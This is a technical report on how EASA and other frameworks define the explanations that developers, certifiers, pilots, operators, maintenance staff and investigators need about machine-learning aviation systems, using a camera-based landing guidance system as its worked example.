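# Who needs which explanations of AI in aviation, and how those needs enter the safety case

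## How aircraft systems are approved and what machine learning changes

Aviation authorities approve new aircraft equipment only after its maker shows that it is acceptably safe. They designed their methods for software that engineers write line by line, with a written requirement behind each line. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, and a training procedure uses them to produce a program whose internal numerical values nobody chose. Companies have proposed such programs for finding runways in camera images, suggesting radio frequencies and taxiing airliners. Engineers, regulators, pilots, mechanics and accident investigators would each need different information to understand these systems well enough to do their jobs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "explainability" to mean a system's capability to give people suitable information on how it produces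 its results. Which information is suitable depends on each person's responsibilities.

### The chain of responsibility

An aircraft manufacturer designs the aeroplane as a whole and applies for design approval to the aviation authority, which is EASA in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The manufacturer buys much of the equipment, such as displays and flight computers, from suppliers who develop it to the manufacturer's specification and deliver the safety evidence with the hardware. The authority usually reviews a sample of the plans, analyses and test results. It also approves organisations. EASA expects airlines and design, maintenance and training organisations to reassess their internal processes, from staff competence to record-keeping, when they adopt AI.

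Once the aircraft enters service, the operator, usually an airline, trains the crews and turns the manufacturer's manuals into its own procedures. European rules also require it to identify the risks of any change in its operations and to check that its countermeasures work. Pilots use the equipment in flight. Maintenance staff work through defined tasks, sign for each one, and return the aircraft to service only with a signed release. By EASA's count, more than a hundred states are responsible for the maintenance of aircraft on their registers, while only about a dozen oversee the design of large aeroplanes. After an accident or serious incident, investigators look for causes in order to prevent a repetition. They normally work for a separate body, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, rather than for the authority.

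People later in this chain can act only on what people before them wrote down. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance for large aeroplanes, implements that instruction.

### Severity, probability and assurance

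A safety assessment starts from what happens when a system fails. Engineers list the failure conditions, meaning the ways in which a function can disappear or go wrong, and place each in one of five severity classes. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more care the developers have to take. For large aeroplanes the usual correspondence is this:

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest accepted average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
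|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or on the crew's workload | No target | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, as a reference value | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to work accurately, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
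| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Sassofia (2024), a training company that restates EASA's guidance, explains the two strictest targets. The target for hazardous failures is "extremely remote", meaning that the failure should not happen to any given aeroplane in its life but may happen a few times across all aeroplanes of the type. An "extremely improbable" failure should not happen in the life of the whole fleet. A separate Sassofia (2024) article puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour.

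The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. According to the magazine Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. If a tenth of them stemmed from aircraft systems, that made four per ten million hours, and regulators set a goal of fewer than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the remaining step. If a large aircraft is assumed to have a hundred failure conditions that could each kill, dividing 10⁻⁷ by a hundred means each may occur at most once in 10⁹ hours. Both the tenth and the hundred are round assumptions, so the figure is better read as an agreed convention than as a measured boundary between safe and unsafe.

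A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer can show by testing that a system meets the target. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

This arithmetic does not work for software, which does not wear out. Software fails because of mistakes it already contains, and two identical copies make the same mistake at the same moment. Aviation safety assessments therefore treat only hardware as subject to random failure, as EASA explains, and give software no failure rate. Instead, software goes through development assurance, which is planned work to prevent, find and correct mistakes. The amount of work rises with the severity of the failure a mistake could cause. DO-178C, the industry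 standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. The levels in the table are starting points, since designers can sometimes justify a lower one for a part that has an independent backup.

### From requirement to code to test

Much of that work consists of tracing. Take an invented example, a landing gear warning. The requirement for the aeroplane reads: warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet above the ground and the gear is not locked down. The software team derives a more exact requirement from it, which names the signals: the warning is on if the measured height is less than 500 feet and the gear-locked signal is false, and otherwise it is off. A programmer then writes one line:

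`warning = (height < 500) && !gear_locked;`

Three tests follow from the requirement. The warning must come on at 499 feet with the gear unlocked. It must stay off at 500 feet with the gear unlocked, a test that would catch the error of typing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It must also stay off at 499 feet with the gear locked. Together, the tests show that each of the two conditions can change the result on its own, which DO-178C requires at level A.

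The tracing runs in both directions. Every requirement needs code and a test before the work is finished, and developers must remove or justify any code that has no requirement. A reviewer from the authority can ask why the number 500 is there and get an answer that traces back to the safety of the aeroplane.

### What training puts in place of written code

A trained model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, its parameters. A neural network is one such function, which passes its input through successive layers of multiplication and addition with a simple non-linear step after most of them. Write it as f(x; θ), where x is an image and θ stands for all the parameters together. In supervised learning, the type that EASA's guidance covers most fully, people first label the examples; for runway images, they mark the four corners of the runway. A cost function then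 measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels:

C(θ) = the average, over all examples, of the distance between f(xᵢ; θ) and the label yᵢ

The training program calculates which small change to the parameters θ would lower the cost C, makes that change (θ becomes θ − η∇C(θ), where η sets the step size), and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the data, the shape of the network and the cost function, but the training procedure sets the parameters.

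The only true answer to the reviewer's question about any one parameter is that its value, in combination with all the others, gave a low cost on these images. No single parameter represents the left-hand corner of the runway the way 500 represented a height. Engineers can still trace the code that does the multiplication, but the same code would detect runways or cats depending on θ. Checking which lines of code the tests have run also proves little, because a network has few branches and one image runs nearly all of its code.

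An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours contains 786,432 numbers. The missing requirement, if written like the one for the gear warning, would have to define a runway corner in terms of those numbers, in haze, low sun and shadow. No such definition exists, which is the main reason for using machine learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements passed down from the system may not fully describe a learned behaviour, and adds that nobody can separate that behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

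A team can still require that a machine learning model's error stay within certain bounds, and test whether it does. But reviewers lose the step between setting requirements and testing, where they would have checked that the design works for a reason that also holds in cases nobody tested. EASA's substitute for that step is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training.

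Trained models also don't fit the rule that only hardware has a failure rate, because a model gives wrong answers on some fraction of images even when every part works as built. Where an assessment needs numbers, EASA wants applicants to use the model's measured performance to estimate conservatively how often it will fail, with a margin for data it has never processed. The agency concedes that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is hard and needs more research, and it warns that such error figures are averages. A model with an excellent average may still fail every time at one particular airport.

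EASA will at first accept supervised-learning applications only if their trained components contain no items at assurance levels A or B.

### EASA's levels of AI

Assurance levels depend on the consequences of failure. EASA's AI levels are a separate scale, based on how work and authority are divided between the system and its user. EASA's conference paper distinguishes four AI levels.

At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to any decision. The paper gives no example, but a model that sorts archived flight recordings by weather seems to fit if nobody acts on the result. At Level 1, the system supports a person who makes the decisions. EASA splits this level into 1A, where the system helps with information, and 1B, where it helps the person choose. A program that picks a radio frequency out of a controller's spoken message and offers it to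 the pilot for confirmation belongs to 1B.

Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically while a person oversees them and can step in at any time. EASA's example is Boeing's experimental taxi system, which receives the controller's clearance by radio, plans a route and steers the aircraft along it. The crew can override it throughout. At Level 3, called advanced automation, human intervention is limited or absent. For example, one person might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight when an alert sounds. EASA's 2024 guidance stops at Level 2, but the draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June extends to Level 3, including operations with no user present.

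A system's AI level is set by the most it can do and does not change with its operating mode. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

### The example: a camera-based landing guidance system

The Swiss company Daedalean developed the Visual Landing System for small private aircraft, and EASA uses it as a worked example in its 2024 guidance. The fullest description is *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), by Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues at Daedalean, from a project with the FAA. They cite figures that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and argue that a camera can keep guiding a pilot when satellite navigation fails or is jammed. They flew a prototype in Florida in March 2021 on uncertified computer hardware.

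The system's main input comes from its only external sensor, a forward-looking, high-resolution camera on the aircraft. EASA's breakdown of functions also includes GPS position, terrain elevation and phase of flight, which come from the aircraft itself. The system then processes the data in steps.

1. A neural network, together with tracking software, detects the runways in view.
2. The pilot selects one, or the system takes the runway from the flight plan.
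3. A second network receives the part of the image around that runway and extracts its geometry.
4. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, and smooths the result over time.
5. The same software works out how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the intended glide path, and how far above or below it.

Alongside these steps, a monitor checks whether the images resemble those on which the developers have shown the system to work. If they do not, or if the estimated uncertainty is high, the system switches off its guidance.

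In cruise, the display lists the visible runways with a confidence for each. During the descent, it shows the selected runway, the aircraft's relative position, the deviations from the glide path and the system's health, with uncertainties for the position and the deviations. It also shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked.

Operation is limited to hard-surface runways, in daylight, in weather good enough to fly by eye. Within these limits, EASA lists the quantities that the training data must cover, including altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, time of day, and image brightness and contrast. Together, such limits form the operational design domain, the conditions for which developers design a trained model and show that it works.

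The pilot flies the approach by looking out of the window and treats the guidance as additional information. The pilot still chooses the runway, judges whether the display agrees with the view outside, and decides whether to land or go around. If the guidance disappears, the pilot carries on without it.

EASA places the system at Level 1A because it offers information and suggests no action. This classification is open to question, since EASA's own list of functions includes a signal that a landing should be aborted, which looks very much like help with a decision and so like Level 1B.

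Despite its modest AI level, the system can contribute to failures up to the hazardous class, according to EASA's assessment. Wrong guidance that looks right is an obvious way this could happen. On a large aeroplane, the hazardous class would normally require assurance level B, which EASA does not yet accept for trained components. Authorities set less demanding requirements for the smallest aircraft at the same severity, and Balduzzi and colleagues chose general aviation as a low-risk place to start. They also studied a fully autonomous version. EASA notes that if the guidance were connected to an autopilot, engineers would have to consider failures worse than hazardous, and the system would probably move up to AI Level 2 or higher.

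## What transparency means for each role

A pilot using the landing guidance system thirty seconds before touchdown has no use for the training images or the model's parameters, but an engineer looking for the cause of an error needs both. The same system can be transparent to one and opaque to the other, so calling it transparent means little without naming a role and a task.

### Four terms and three cases

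Transparency here means that people in a given role can get the information about a system that they need for their task. Explainability is narrower and covers only information about how the system produces its results. EASA's full definition requires this information to be "understandable, reliable, and relevant", with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is a particular piece of this information. For example, the picture of the runway on the pilot's display is an explanation because it marks the corners from which the software calculates the deviation.

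Whether information is interpretable depends on the person who receives it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, rail and car companies in Toulouse, calls a representation interpretable if a person can connect it with a mental model. Pictures of a falling ball are interpretable because people know how things fall. The white paper contrasts this with completeness, which means that a description is good enough for the person's goal. For example, a description of a ball's motion can leave out general relativity if the goal is to predict the ball's path. Completeness depends on precision (how much detail the person needs to reason correctly) and scope (the conditions under which the explanation holds).

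Precision and ease of interpretation often conflict. A printout of every parameter in the runway network is precise, but nobody can interpret it. The sentence "the network looks for the edges of the runway" is easy to interpret but too vague to predict an error from. Delseny and colleagues also offer a practical test of understanding, which is whether a person can work out how a system will behave without trying it.

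If the developers gave the authority all the training images, code, parameters and training logs, a reviewer could recalculate any output exactly and still not know why the network puts a corner in one place rather than two metres away. These records are enough to check that the delivered version is the one the developers tested, but not to judge whether the design will work at an untested airport.

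A plausible explanation can also misstate how the model worked. Suppose a network locates the corners of a runway, and an explanation program highlights the white stripes at the start of the runway as the reason for the network's answer. Engineers find this convincing because a person would use the stripes too, but the network actually relied on the contrast between asphalt and grass. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes one way this happens. Some explanation programs build a second model that imitates the original, and the reasons they give may hold only for the imitation. The paper argues that an invented explanation can be worse than none because it misleads. It suggests changing the supposed reason and checking whether the behaviour changes. If someone paints out the stripes and the network still places the corners where it did before,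 the explanation is probably wrong.

In the remaining case, a system has passed extensive tests but gives no reasons for its output. For example, the landing guidance system could show only a deviation, with no marked picture. A pilot could still sensibly rely on it within the tested conditions, as pilots rely on satellite receivers whose calculations they could not explain. The test results would give the authority some of the transparency it needs, although the system would not be explainable to the pilot. But if the network made a mistake, the pilot could notice it only by looking outside.

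### EASA's four groups

EASA sorts the people who need explanations into four groups:

- those who develop AI applications, such as software engineers and data scientists
- those who approve them, such as certification authorities
- those who work with them in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers
- those who analyse afterwards what an application did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators

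The agency then sorts the needs of the four groups into two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability serves the end users, who work with the system during operations, while development and post-operations explainability serves everybody else. EASA keeps this division in the draft guidance of June 2026, according to the unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). The guidance is not binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation.

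EASA's motives for each kind of explainability are as follows:

| Development and post-operations | Operation |
|---|---|
| Make the system trustworthy | Help build the end user's trust |
| Establish causal links between the model's input and output | Help the end user anticipate what the AI will do |
| Find the model's boundaries and help to fix it | Help the end user understand its actions and decisions |
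| Reveal unwanted bias in the data or the model | |
| Find and explain errors, or inputs on which the model performs poorly | |
| Support certification and oversight | |
| Support continuous analysis of the system's behaviour | |
| Support the investigation of accidents and incidents | |

The left-hand column covers people with very different jobs. EASA writes that they all want a very detailed view of the system's inner function. This is true of developers and often of investigators, but such a view of a network doesn't help an airline mechanic decide whether to replace a camera. EASA also classifies maintenance staff inconsistently. It counts them with developers as engineers in one sentence but puts them with investigators in the list of four groups.

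The right-hand column also has problems. More trust is a benefit only when the system is right, so a better aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The column also omits finding errors. A similar, earlier list that Delseny and colleagues compiled from previous research included enabling end users to identify errors in the model. EASA gives this task to "the relevant stakeholders" in development and post-operations, but for the landing guidance system, the pilot is the only person who can catch an error before it does harm.

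### How others divide the roles

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, lists four recipients of explanations: the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the investigator. They need different explanations because their prior knowledge and purposes differ. A designer wants to debug the model, an investigator or authority wants to examine a problem that occurred in flight, and a pilot wants a decision justified before acting on it.

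Delseny and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into three profiles. Regular users need information that is easy to interpret and contains few details. Model developers need completeness above all. Regulators, whom the white paper calls external entities, need enough information to gain confidence in the design. They may also ask the applicant to demonstrate that the system is explainable to its regular users, and would then have to judge explanations that they would not find useful themselves.

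The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) takes a wider view in IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. As Winikoff and colleagues summarise it, the standard has five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Transparency in the standard is also much broader than explainability. Bystanders should be warned that sensors are collecting information, and certifiers should be told how the developers verified the system, though neither kind of information explains how a system produced a result.

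| Role | EASA | Vidot and colleagues | Delseny and colleagues | IEEE 7001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot or other end user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance staff | Yes | No | No | No |
| Investigator | Yes | Yes | No separate group | Yes |
| Airline as an organisation | No | No | No | No |
| Public | No | No | No | Yes |
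| Lawyers and expert witnesses | No | No | No | Yes |

Agreement among the three aviation lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on more than one of them. Gabreau, of Airbus, contributed to both the white paper and the survey. Guillaume Soudain, who wrote EASA's guidance, reviewed the white paper. None of the four lists includes the airline, although it has to decide whether its crews may use the system and under what conditions. EASA came closer to including it in September 2026, when it described transparency as information that "users, organisations and authorities" need.

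IEEE 7001 has a separate transparency scale for each of its five groups. The scale for end users runs from 0 to 5. The examples here apply it to the landing guidance system:

- **0:** The user gets no transparency.
- **1:** The user gets general information on how the system works, including the data behind it where relevant. A pilot's manual could provide this.
- **2:** The same information is interactive, for example in a training program.
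- **3:** The system can answer "why?" questions about specific cases, such as why the guidance disappeared at 400 feet.
- **4:** It can answer "what if?" questions, such as whether the guidance would have stayed on with the sun behind the aircraft.
- **5:** It explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs and situation.

A higher level is not always more useful to a pilot. "Why?" and "what if?" questions are valuable in training or after a flight, but a pilot has no time to ask them just before touchdown. The landing guidance system also does not fit a single level. Its display adapts to the phase of flight, which is a small step towards level 5, but neither EASA nor Daedalean describes a way for the pilot to ask it questions, as level 3 requires. A single score would hide this and would not show whether the explanations are true, which is why Winikoff and colleagues ask about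 their reliability separately.

### What people ask for in interviews

The lists come mostly from experts reasoning about what each role ought to need, and interviews offer a partial check. Winikoff and colleagues describe a study in which Hoffman and colleagues asked a range of stakeholders what they wanted to know. The interviewees needed explanations of single cases as well as general explanations of a system, including its assumptions, biases and limits. They found it helpful when a general explanation referred to particular cases, and they considered cases at the edge of what the system could handle especially important. They also valued things other than software-generated explanations, such as access to the developers and to practitioners they trusted.

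In another study in the same review, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers at IBM, using a bank of questions on six topics: the input data, the outputs, the system's performance, how it works overall, why it did or did not do something, and what would happen if things were different. The designers make products for end users, so the study is at best indirect evidence of what end users want. Still, both studies suggest that people care about a system's limits and performance as much as about its reasons.

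### Five variables behind the differences

The roles need different information because their work differs in five respects, of which the most important is the **decision to be made**. Information about the landing guidance system helps a pilot only if it could affect whether the pilot follows the guidance, ignores it or goes around. Developers can change the training data or narrow the conditions in which the system may be used, so they need to know what would make the system's errors less frequent.

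**Time** limits how much anyone can take in. A small aeroplane flying at 70 knots on a three-degree glide path takes about 80 seconds to descend from 500 feet to the ground, and about 30 seconds from 200 feet. According to Delseny and colleagues, a person who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system needs to understand the situation, the reason for taking over, the problem the system has not solved, and the available actions. An explanation of the model's internal logic is unnecessary and may slow the response. But Delseny and colleagues consider the reasons essential when a doctor reviews a computer's diagnosis, because the doctor has to choose between possible diagnoses and has time to think.

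**Expertise** determines which terms a person will understand in an explanation. A data scientist can read a chart of errors by image contrast, while a pilot would rather know that the guidance is less accurate in haze. The pilot may also notice that the "haze" in the training images looks nothing like haze from a cockpit.

People who ask the same question can have different **access** to the evidence. Developers and investigators both want to know why an output was wrong. The developer can run the model again on any image, but the investigator may have only what the aircraft recorded. An authority has the documents it receives or requests. EASA advises authorities to consider what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

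**Accountability** affects the form of the information. An authority has to justify its approval with evidence that others can check, and a mechanic signs for a defined task. EASA considers that AI at Levels 1 and 2 does not change accountability. A pilot who follows wrong guidance therefore remains accountable for the conduct of the flight, so it is unreasonable to withhold the limits of the guidance from the pilot.

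The table applies these variables to the landing guidance system. No authority has adopted it, and the times are rough.

| Role | Decision | Time | Expertise | Access | Accountable for | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Change the data, model or limits of use; release the system | Weeks to months | Machine learning and aircraft systems | Complete | The design and its evidence | Errors by condition, the images behind them, tests of suspected causes |
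| Authority | Approve, restrict or refuse | Months | Certification; often less machine learning than the applicant | Documents and tests supplied or requested | The approval | Evidence that the limits, test results and safety assessment agree |
| Pilot | Follow the guidance, ignore it or go around | Seconds in flight, hours in training | Flying | Display, manual, training | Conduct of the flight | Current output, signs that it may be wrong, known limits |
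| Operator | Whether, where and with which crews to use the system | Days to weeks | Flight operations | Manuals, supplier's notices, crew reports | Managing operational risks | Limits at its own airports, changes between versions, known errors |
| Maintenance staff | Repair, replace or release | Minutes to hours | Aircraft equipment | Fault messages, test equipment, manuals | The work they sign for | Whether the camera, its alignment and the software version are correct |
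| Investigator | Which causes to name, what to recommend | Months | Accident analysis, with outside specialists | Recordings, wreckage, manufacturer's help | The findings | Inputs, outputs and displays with their times, and the exact software version |

### One wrong output

A hypothetical case shows how much the information differs between roles. A runway is 30 metres wide and has a 20-metre-wide paved strip along its left side. The network places both left-hand corners of the runway on the outer edge of the strip. The software therefore calculates a runway width of 50 metres and a centreline 10 metres too far to the left. A pilot who followed the guidance to the ground would land 5 metres inside the left edge of the real runway. The image resembles the training images and the estimated uncertainty is low, so the monitor leaves the guidance on.

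The system cannot warn the **pilot** of the error, because none of its checks has found a problem. The low uncertainty also makes the error more convincing. But the pilot may see in the marked picture that two of the corners lie on the strip, especially if the manual and the training have already explained that paved strips can cause this error. The pilot then needs to know only that the guidance is unreliable on this approach and that the right response is to land by eye or go around.

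The **developers** need the original image, the four corner positions and the model version. They should also find out how many training images contain paved strips, and whether the people who labelled them marked the wrong edge. To test the suspected cause, they can replace the strip with grass in the image and see whether the corners move back.

The **authority** mainly needs to know whether the approved conditions include runways of this kind. If they do, it needs the error rate for those runways alone as well as the average. It also needs to know why the monitor did not react and whether the safety assessment considered guidance that is wrong by 10 metres with low stated uncertainty.

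The **operator** needs a list of affected airports, or a description of the strip clear enough to make one, so it can forbid use of the guidance there and inform its crews. **Maintenance staff** need to know that replacing the camera will not help, because a misaligned camera would tend to shift the guidance at every runway, whereas this error depends on the pavement. After an accident, **investigators** need the image and corners that the system recorded, what the display showed at each moment, and what the pilot did. An explanation that the developers generate later with a newer version of the model may describe a different error.

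### Passengers and the public

Passengers do not fit any of EASA's four groups. They do not operate, approve or repair the system, and once on board they cannot act on an explanation of its output. They do decide whether to fly, which rules to support as citizens, and whether to seek compensation after an accident. For these decisions they need to know what the system does, who checked it, who is responsible and, after a failure, what has changed. People who live under an approach path have a similar interest, although they have not chosen to fly.

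In its 2023 roadmap, EASA listed public confidence in aviation products with AI among the issues it still had to address. It began by asking professionals. In EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a survey from 2024 and 2025, they gave AI an average rating of 4.4 out of 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Their concerns included AI's performance, data protection, accountability and safety. Aerospace Testing International reports that a strong majority stressed the need for robust regulation and supervision, and that respondents worried about people losing skills when AI takes over their tasks.

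Two-thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of eight hypothetical scenarios, but this is weak evidence of broad opposition to any single scenario. If opinions on the scenarios were independent and each had the same rejection rate, a rate of only 13% would produce this result, because 1 − 0.87⁸ is about 0.67. If the same people rejected all eight, each scenario's rejection rate would be 67%.

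EASA is due to follow with a survey of the public in 2026. According to Money.ro, a Romanian news site, it covers five scenarios: automatic drone landings, traffic management before flights, predictive maintenance, aircraft that taxi by themselves, and airport planning. EASA wants to know whether people would let AI make recommendations or decisions, and whether they think human operators must be able to intervene at any time. It will compare the answers with those of the professionals, but public approval will not replace certification.

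Both surveys are mainly about acceptance, which is different from transparency. A passenger may accept a system without knowing anything about it, or reject it after reading a full and accurate account. To find out what the public needs to know, EASA would have to ask people which information they want and test whether they understand it. IEEE 7001 is the better starting point because it treats the public as a separate group with its own scale.

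### People with two roles

Winikoff and colleagues report that the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. This conflicts with another assumption of classifying people by role, that each person has only one.

A test pilot needs two kinds of explanation for the same flight. On the approach, the test pilot has the same few seconds as any other pilot and needs the same display. After landing, the test pilot helps the developers find out why the corners were wrong, and needs the recorded images and the error analysis. A test pilot who has studied the network's mistakes with paved strips will look for them on the next flight, so if that pilot catches an error easily, this is poor evidence that an ordinary customer would. The developers need trials with pilots who know only what is in the manual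 and the normal training.

Dual roles are especially common in the small private aircraft for which Daedalean designed the system, because the owner often flies the aircraft and also makes the decisions that an airline would make as operator. The owner can read a notice about paved strips at home and decide not to use the guidance at certain airfields, but on the approach needs little beyond the marked picture. Attaching information needs to tasks is therefore safer than attaching them to people or job titles. If the manufacturer gives this customer only a pilot's manual, the operator's information is missing, and there is no airline safety department to request it.

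## What developers can and cannot explain about a trained model

The developers of the landing guidance system have full access to the model, but they still need explanations of it, for example to find errors that an average conceals, or gaps and biases in the data. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of the data behind an airborne detector of military and civilian vehicles. The check found images with unusual lighting, and some records that lacked details of light or weather. Without those details, a team cannot tell whether its model does worse in haze.

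Developers also look for unwanted cues, which accompany the right answer in the training images but have nothing to do with it. Suppose most of the photographed runways have a hangar near the left corner. A network could learn to use the hangar to locate the corner, and would pass any test on photographs of the same airports. Developers cannot readily distinguish such a model from one that has learned something general by test results alone, as Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*.

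Finally, developers have to find out where the model stops working, because they set the operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of such a domain for vision-based landing. The distance along the approach runs from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08, or about 150 metres. The aircraft may be up to 4 degrees to either side of the approach path and bank by up to 10 degrees.

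### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA wants learning assurance to show that the trained component meets its requirements, that it generalises (performs adequately on new data) and that it is robust (copes with adverse conditions). Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and climbs back up through the tests. EASA stretches the V into a W because developers verify a model twice, once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The steps are as follows:

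1. **Requirements.** Engineers specify the component's performance, its operational design domain and the quality of the data, including their origin, accuracy and labelling.
2. **Data.** The team collects, labels and cleans the data and divides them into three sets. The training set adjusts the parameters, the validation set helps to choose between candidate models, and the test set is for the final check. In safety-related applications, the test set may not share a single data point with the others.
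3. **Preparation for training.** Developers choose the type of model, the cost function and the acceptable error, and estimate how much worse the model could perform on new data.
4. **Training.** They train the model, measure it on the validation set, and repeat this until it performs well enough.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** They run it on the test set, then add disturbances such as sensor noise, fog, and inputs from outside the domain. If they change the model in response to the results, they may need a new test set.
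6. **Implementation.** They convert the model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, which can involve a different number format.
7. **Verification of the converted model.** They repeat the test-set measurements, explain any differences and connect the model to the real camera.
8. **Verification of the verification.** They confirm that the tests covered every requirement and the whole domain. Conventional tests of the complete system follow.

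EASA does not yet accept models that go on learning in service, since these would no longer be the models that the developers verified.

Developers have difficulty showing that the data cover the domain. EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the images in each combination. The published domain for vision-based landing has six parameters, so dividing each into ten intervals gives a million combinations, not counting light or weather. For the performance check, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is manageable because fifteen pairs with a hundred combinations each make 1,500. But a check of pairs can miss an error that needs three conditions at once, such as a paved strip, low sun and an approach from the left.

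The estimate in step 3 is harder still. One classical bound on the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in operation is:

gap < √( [d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N )

N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how many different patterns a model of this type could fit. With ten million images, δ = 0.01 and d = 100,000 (a low figure for an image network), the bound is 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in training could have an error rate of up to 24% in operation. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

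A large test set gives a more useful figure. If it contains 10,000 independent images that are representative of operations, then by a standard statistical inequality the true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. But successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 50 approaches are much weaker evidence.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (*ML meets aerospace*, 2024) applied EASA's process to a small network that identifies aircraft lamps from their voltage and current. They report complying with the development process and meeting key objectives, but criticise the guidance for lacking detail on how to satisfy its objectives. Their case is also easy, because a curve of voltage against current is far simpler to specify than the appearance of a runway in haze.

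### The development explainability objectives

EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It also accepts that the W-shaped process may not give enough insight into the inner design of a neural network. It therefore adds nine objectives, which it expects to apply at every AI level and to vary mainly with the severity of a possible failure:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
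|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs explained |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet these needs |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate the confidence in its output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Have the system monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence against set limits |
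| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

Under EXP-02, explanations should link input to output, expose bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The third aim is the most ambitious, because explanations of a thousand outputs may reveal that the model relies on an unwanted cue, but they cannot show that there are no others.

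For EXP-03, EASA distinguishes explanations of the model as a whole, such as images that most strongly activate a given part of the network, from explanations of a single output, such as maps of the pixels that influenced it. These examples, which EASA calls illustrative, come from *CoDANN II*, its 2021 report with Daedalean. EXP-03 sets no test of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, so an applicant could document a method that produces convincing but wrong explanations.

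### Attribution maps

An attribution method gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. The simplest method uses derivatives, as training does. If u is the predicted horizontal position of a corner and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's influence is |∂u/∂xᵢ|, which measures how strongly the predicted corner would move if that pixel became slightly brighter. Displayed over the photograph, these numbers form a saliency map. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) applies the same idea to a program that steers aircraft, using a bar chart to show the influence of inputs such as position, heading and distance to the target. Near a no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates dominate the chart. This shows the developers that the program responds to the zone, but not that the aircraft will avoid it.

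A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not which features of those parts it responds to. A bright line along the runway's edge could mean that the network responds to the edge's direction, its colour or its contrast with the grass. The calculation also covers only very small changes to the image. If removing the whole edge would move the predicted corner but brightening one pixel would not, the map can be blank along that edge even though the network relies on it.

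Many methods also produce coarse maps. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too large to separate the fingers of a hand. Valentin and colleagues write that a distant runway may be less than ten pixels wide in landing images, and that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. A cell that size could cover both the runway and a paved strip beside it.

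Vidot and colleagues cite a principle that a system should give no explanation for inputs outside its scope. Saliency methods do not satisfy this principle on their own, because they produce a map for a picture of a car park just as they do for a picture of a runway.

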